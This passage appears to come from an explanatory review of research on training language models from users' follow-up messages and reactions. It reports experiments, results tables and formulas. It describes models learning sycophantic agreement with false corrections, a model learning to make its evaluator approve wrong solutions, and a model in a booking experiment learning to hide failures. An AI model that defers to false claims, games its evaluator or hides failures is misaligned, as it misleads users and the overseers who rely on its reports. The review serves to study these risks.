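Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used follow-up messages to rewrite whole answers. They selected messages that seemed to contain feedback and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its answer based on that feedback. They then trained the same model with DPO to prefer the revision to the original. Each training example also included a summary of up to five of the user's preferences, drawn from the user's earlier messages. With this summary, the model can learn to give vegan recipes to users who usually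 want them, rather than to everyone who asks for pasta.

To avoid training Llama on answers by GPT models, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with answers from Llama. A user's complaint may therefore be about a fault in ChatGPT's answer that isn't in Llama's.

They compared this method with one in which the model wrote a new answer without seeing the original or the user's reaction. In the user-based test, OpenAI's o3 judged whether a particular user would prefer the model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The table gives win rates for the first two tests and a score for Arena-Hard, an earlier version of ArenaHard-v2.

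| Training | User-based test | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers without the follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Revisions based on the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the follow-up message, which added 5.7 points on the user-based test but only 0.5 and 1.2 on the other two. Adding the user's preferences to the prompt raised the user-based test score to 54.9. Ten human judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time.

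The results also depended heavily on filtering. A reward model scored both answers, and the researchers discarded any revision that scored below the original. They also removed pairs that suggested the request was unclear or poor. Training raised the user-based result by 23.4 points with the filters and 2.5 points without them. The reward model's scores therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the users' complaints.

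Jin and colleagues also tested feedback that locates an error without correcting it. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, in which people had already marked the wrong steps, and had a simulated user write comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." They had the model revise the solutions, then trained it on the revisions. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They did not test revisions made without the comments, so it is unclear how much knowing the faulty step helped. The simulated user also never objected to a step that people had marked as right.

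### What a mistaken objection teaches

Real users sometimes misstate what they asked for. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a 2,000-word essay and then complains, "i said 2000 + word". The user hadn't asked for more than 2,000 words, although the essay, at around 9,500 characters, was probably too short anyway. The researchers treat the message as clear feedback. They instruct the model to follow safety guidelines when revising an answer, even if the user suggests otherwise, but they don't instruct it to check whether the user is right.

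With rescoring, the damage from a false correction depends on how much the correction shifts the model's probabilities. Suppose the model correctly gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.7 and the user insists that the landings began on Monday the 5th. If the probability in hindsight falls to 0.1, the advantage is −1.9, and training pushes the model away from the right day. If it falls only to 0.65, the advantage is −0.07, and training changes the model little. A model that already defers too readily to users will therefore learn more of their errors. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in assistants, which tended to adopt views that users stated, and its own experiments suggest why a specific false correction is especially risky. For short factual questions, almost all of the persuasive effect came from the answer the user proposed, and very little came from the statement that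 the model was wrong.

As well as learning a false fact, the model could learn over many conversations to agree whenever someone objects. Each turn of a conversation becomes a separate training example, with the earlier turns as context. If the model abandons "Tuesday" after the objection and the user replies "Thanks", the apology and the wrong date may become more likely. If the model defends "Tuesday" and the user objects again, the words of that defence may become less likely.

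Even users who are always right might have this effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on greatest common divisor problems in which users proposed correct answers and the model confirmed them. The model then confirmed wrong answers too, as an earlier study by Azarbal and colleagues had found. The model was trained on example conversations rather than by rescoring, but conversations in which a model accepts valid corrections contain a similar pattern.

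Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users may encourage evasive or misleading answers and that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt on how to interpret feedback, but they didn't test this, and they report no experiment with mistaken objections.

Their theoretical argument for the method doesn't remove the concern. They assume that users choose their next message according to how much they value the result, and that the model interprets it as a perfect statistical reasoner would. The average advantage of a whole answer is then

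$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the value of the answer to the user and $Z$ is a normalising term. The researchers call these assumptions idealized. Even if they held, $r$ would measure what the user wants, and some users want agreement.

### Possible remedies

Li and colleagues' sorting of feedback offers some protection, because training ignores conflicting and unclear points. The instructions for sorting also warn that a user's mention of something is no evidence that the request required it. The hindsight policy then sees only the required fixes. A second term in the loss, with half the weight of the first, keeps the model close to its original behaviour:

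$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{hindsight}}\big)+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}\big).$$

With this version, Qwen3-8B rose to 84.40 on IFEval and 47.02 on AlpacaEval, whereas rescoring with the whole message had lowered both scores. This version also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the sorting may not explain all of the difference. Another model reviewed 500 points from real conversations that the method had classed as required fixes, and its judgments matched 84.4% of those decisions.

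Li and colleagues didn't test false corrections. The same model does the sorting and the learning, so it is likely to miss errors on subjects it has little information about.

Letting the model reason first might help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that even an uninformative challenge can help a model correct itself if it can reason before answering. The hindsight policy can't do this because it scores an existing answer immediately after reading the objection. A developer could have the model first write an assessment of the objection and include it in the hindsight prompt, although this would make the method slower.

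Developers can also train models directly to withstand mistaken users. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can make a model less responsive to good evidence. The paper distinguishes between abandoning a correct answer under pressure and changing a wrong one because of reliable information, such as a reference note. *Pigeonholing* (2026) proposes a training method intended to improve both self-correction and resistance to users' errors. A fair test of rescoring would include true and false objections to the same kinds of answer and measure the trained model's accuracy before and after a user objects.

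Checking training examples individually may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on pairs of answers that seem neutral can still pass on a tendency to give in to users. The tendency is hard to detect in any one pair and shows up only across the whole dataset. A developer who trains on users' messages would therefore also need to test the finished model with objections known to be false.

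## Learning every night from users' reactions: when politeness hides failure

People often thank an assistant that has failed them, so an assistant that trains on its users' reactions can learn to repeat its failures. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned very small models every night on the attempts that a judge accepted, in 127 runs lasting up to a year. Models that judged their own work improved and then got worse. Models did better for a while when a separate model judged their work from users' reactions, provided that this judge could tell approval from politeness and that users could see whether the task was done. The study is a new preprint by one author, and all its users were simulated.

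### A day's work and a night's training

The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, where a user's data need never leave the device. Most runs used the smaller model and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model received a request, searched and browsed, and either bought something or ran out of steps after 15. The shop scored each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the request. Each day had four stages:

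1. The model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt.
2. A judge decided which attempts should become lessons.
3. Overnight, fine-tuning on these and other recent lessons updated a small add-on module, while the base model stayed fixed.
4. In the morning, the model took an exam on 50 tasks that it never trained on. The exam score was its average reward, multiplied by 100.

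The model could also learn from a rejected attempt, but it had to produce the correction itself. If the user said "I said size 9", the model tried the task once more with that comment and a short hint in its prompt. If the judge accepted the second attempt, it became a training example with the hint removed. Kongsilp also paired it with the failed attempt as preference data for DPO.

### Models that judged themselves

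The first experiment compared four judges without any training, using five 14-day runs for each. One of the runs in which the model judged itself crashed, so that condition had only four.

| Judge | Evidence the judge used | Exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | The shop's score, with 0.5 or more counting as success | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen | 41.6 |
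| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model, with the user's words | Its own steps, its purchase and the reaction | 23.1 |
| No training | None | 14.2 |

A fixed rule assigned the stated verdict directly from the reaction the simulator had picked, so no reaction could be misread. The verdict supplied at most seven lessons per run, none of them failures. Three of those runs still reached 54 to 61, while two stayed below 20.

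At first, the models that judged themselves learned almost as fast as those trained on true outcomes. They averaged 55 on day 7, or 45 when they also used the user's words to judge themselves. Scores then fell in all nine runs. Adding the user's words didn't help, at least in this small comparison.

More time didn't help either. In five runs that each lasted a year, models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to their starting level by day 14 and finished at 5. A single run trained on true outcomes finished the year at 61. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the add-on module, including some that froze earlier learning, but scores fell between day 7 and day 14 with all of them.

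These scores mostly reflect whether the model finished a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and those purchases averaged 67 out of 100, for an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of tasks, and those purchases averaged 63, for an overall score of about 62. The model had learned to finish purchases but hadn't learned to choose better products. The runs that collapsed had almost stopped buying.

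When a model judges its own answers, training it also changes the judge. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that accuracy can collapse when a model trains on its own most common answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator approve wrong solutions. Including correct answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

### Thanks for trying

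Kongsilp instead used a second 0.6-billion-parameter model, which stayed fixed during each run, to interpret users' reactions. It received the request, the user's next move and the user's words, but not the assistant's actions. It scored the attempt 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong) or 0 (wrong), or gave no score if the reaction was unclear. Attempts scored 100 or 80 became training examples, with those scored 80 given half weight, while scores of 20 or 0 led to a retry. As in Li and colleagues' method, the assistant learned nothing from unclear reactions.

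The first version learned from about 45,500 reactions, most of them with satisfaction labels from a public dataset. The second learned from the judgments of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, and its training data included invented examples of sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and polite dissatisfaction. The third first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and scored the reaction only if so.

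| User's reaction | First reader | Second reader | Third reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Lesson | Lesson | Lesson |
| "Ok, that works" | Lesson | Half-weight lesson | Half-weight lesson |
| "I guess that'll do" | Lesson | Nothing | Nothing |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | Lesson | Often a lesson | Nothing |

The first reader's weakness did little harm in its own experiment because the simulated user always reacted plainly. Its five runs averaged 39.7 on day 14, compared with 16.1 for models that judged themselves using the user's words, but five runs are too few to be sure of the difference.

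For the next experiment, Kongsilp made the users more realistic. Gemini 3 Flash simulated shoppers who might be terse, picky or very polite. If the assistant bought nothing, about half gave up, and the rest repeated the request or said nothing.

One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The assistant bought nothing, and the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!", then left. The second reader gave this a score of 100 with 92% confidence, so the assistant trained on this failed conversation that night.

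In three of the second reader's five runs, the model learned from between one and three such failures on the first night. Its exam score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. Once a model stops buying, it has no successes to learn from, and the reader may accept another failure each time a user says a polite farewell. In the collapsed runs, at least 96% of lessons were failed attempts.

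The training settings made this worse. Each step counted as a separate example, so a failure that used all 15 steps had about five times the weight of a three-step purchase. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, weighting each lesson equally and waiting for five new lessons before training, but two of the five runs still collapsed.

The third reader made far fewer of these mistakes. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. However, Kongsilp built it after seeing the earlier failures, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's reply. The recorded reactions also came from the same simulated shoppers, so this was not an independent test.

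A larger reader might not solve the problem. Qwen3-32B, which labelled the training data for the third reader, mistook about half of the sarcastic and politely dissatisfied reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

### Good lessons, but too few

With the third reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 with true outcomes. The fifth had already fallen to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60. By then, the third reader did no better than self-judging, while models trained on true outcomes still averaged 62.

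In the four runs, the models received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for those trained on true outcomes, because the reader accepted only 10 to 13% of their good attempts. The decline did not come from a large number of bad lessons, since only 2 to 10% of lessons over the 60 days were failures.

Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the decline, since the first reader's runs had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains. But those runs ended on day 14, before the third reader's runs had declined. Repetition is another possible cause. Each night's training reused roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons, so a lesson stayed in use for about three weeks when two were added each day, but only two or three days when 20 were added. The third reader's runs, unlike the true-outcome runs, also used DPO pairs, and DPO can make even the preferred answer less likely. Kongsilp proposes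 limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would at least show whether scarcity is enough to cause the decline.

### How failures get into the lessons

Kongsilp pooled 97 WebShop runs of 14 days, using only the first two weeks of the longer third-reader experiment. Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final exam scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81, or −0.61 without the runs trained on true outcomes. The number of lessons mattered less than the share of failures.

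The relationship is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is a better test, since all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed in the first two weeks.

Early lessons are risky partly because an untrained model fails so often. If $s$ is the model's success rate, and the judge accepts a proportion $a_{\text{good}}$ of successes and $a_{\text{bad}}$ of failures, then the share of failures among the lessons is

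$$\frac{(1-s)\,a_{\text{bad}}}{(1-s)\,a_{\text{bad}}+s\,a_{\text{good}}}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 40% of successes and 5% of failures. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, a third of the examples it learns from are failures, compared with only 1.4% if it succeeds 90% of the time. The judge's mistakes can therefore be dangerous on the first night but almost harmless a week later if the model has improved that much.

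### When the customer can't see the result

The shoppers in WebShop always knew what the assistant had bought. In the last experiment, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where the assistant changes bookings or orders in a database that the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, and the benchmark checked the final state of the database. The customer could not react twice, so there were no retries and the model learned nothing from a "no".

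In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't cancel them, but the customer thanked it in French and said that was all they needed. The third reader scored this 100. It had interpreted the customer correctly, but the customer was mistaken. Only about 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded, so the other 80% trained the model to repeat failures.

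Three 30-day runs for each model and judge gave these average success rates:

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7B, third reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6B, third reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The clearest difference is the larger model's collapse on airline tasks. The decline on telecom tasks can't be due to customers' thanks alone, because it also happened when the models learned from true outcomes. About three quarters of the true-outcome lessons came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often, and this may have narrowed their skills. Kongsilp did not run a version without training, and changes of less than about 10 points could be due to chance.

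Before any training, the reader approved 30% of failed airline conversations but only 6% of successful ones. At a success rate of 25%, failures would make up 94% of approved conversations. Approval may have been higher for failures because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse, which customers seldom welcome.

Better reading can't solve this problem. If the customer's reaction depends on the outcome only through what the customer knows, information theory gives the limit

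$$I(\text{outcome};\text{reaction})\le I(\text{outcome};\text{what the customer knows}),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing provides about another. A customer who knows nothing about the database can't reveal whether the cancellation went through. The model in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment learned to hide failures, but here the assistant didn't need to hide anything for its failures to become lessons.

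### Are real users like this?

Real users leave many failures unmentioned too. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many conversations had only one user message, but the figure was still 50% when the researchers excluded these. Users may have noticed failures without mentioning them, though, and the model may have mislabeled some conversations.

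Simulated customers may exaggerate the politeness. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers on an earlier version of Kongsilp's customer-service benchmark. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Gemini 3 Flash, which Kongsilp used, scored 62.4 out of 100 for overall resemblance to real users, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that one GPT-based simulator often repeated its request where real users would challenge the assistant, though other simulators behaved more like real users.

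Less polite users would give the reader fewer false signs of success, but they still couldn't report a database error they hadn't seen. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. Some of these people may have missed real errors, but the benchmark's scoring also has known faults.

Learning from reactions has worked with real people who could see the result. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, had people describe abstract shapes for an 8-billion-parameter model to select. Players saw the model's selections and could object at once. A copy of the original model classified their replies as positive or negative, and at most 10% of the replies it called positive were actually negative. Over six rounds of play and training, the share of successful games rose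 from 31% to 82%. When the researchers retested the original model in the last round, only 33% of its games succeeded, so the players' growing experience can't explain the improvement.

Chen and colleagues' best version learned only from positive reactions and retrained from the same starting point each round, using all the data collected so far. Each of Kongsilp's nightly updates built on the previous one and used only recent lessons. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that updated the previous round's model with a different training method, KTO, and it began to produce invalid commands such as "Deselect select". The different method could also have caused this, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining from the same starting point would have prevented the decline in Kongsilp's runs.
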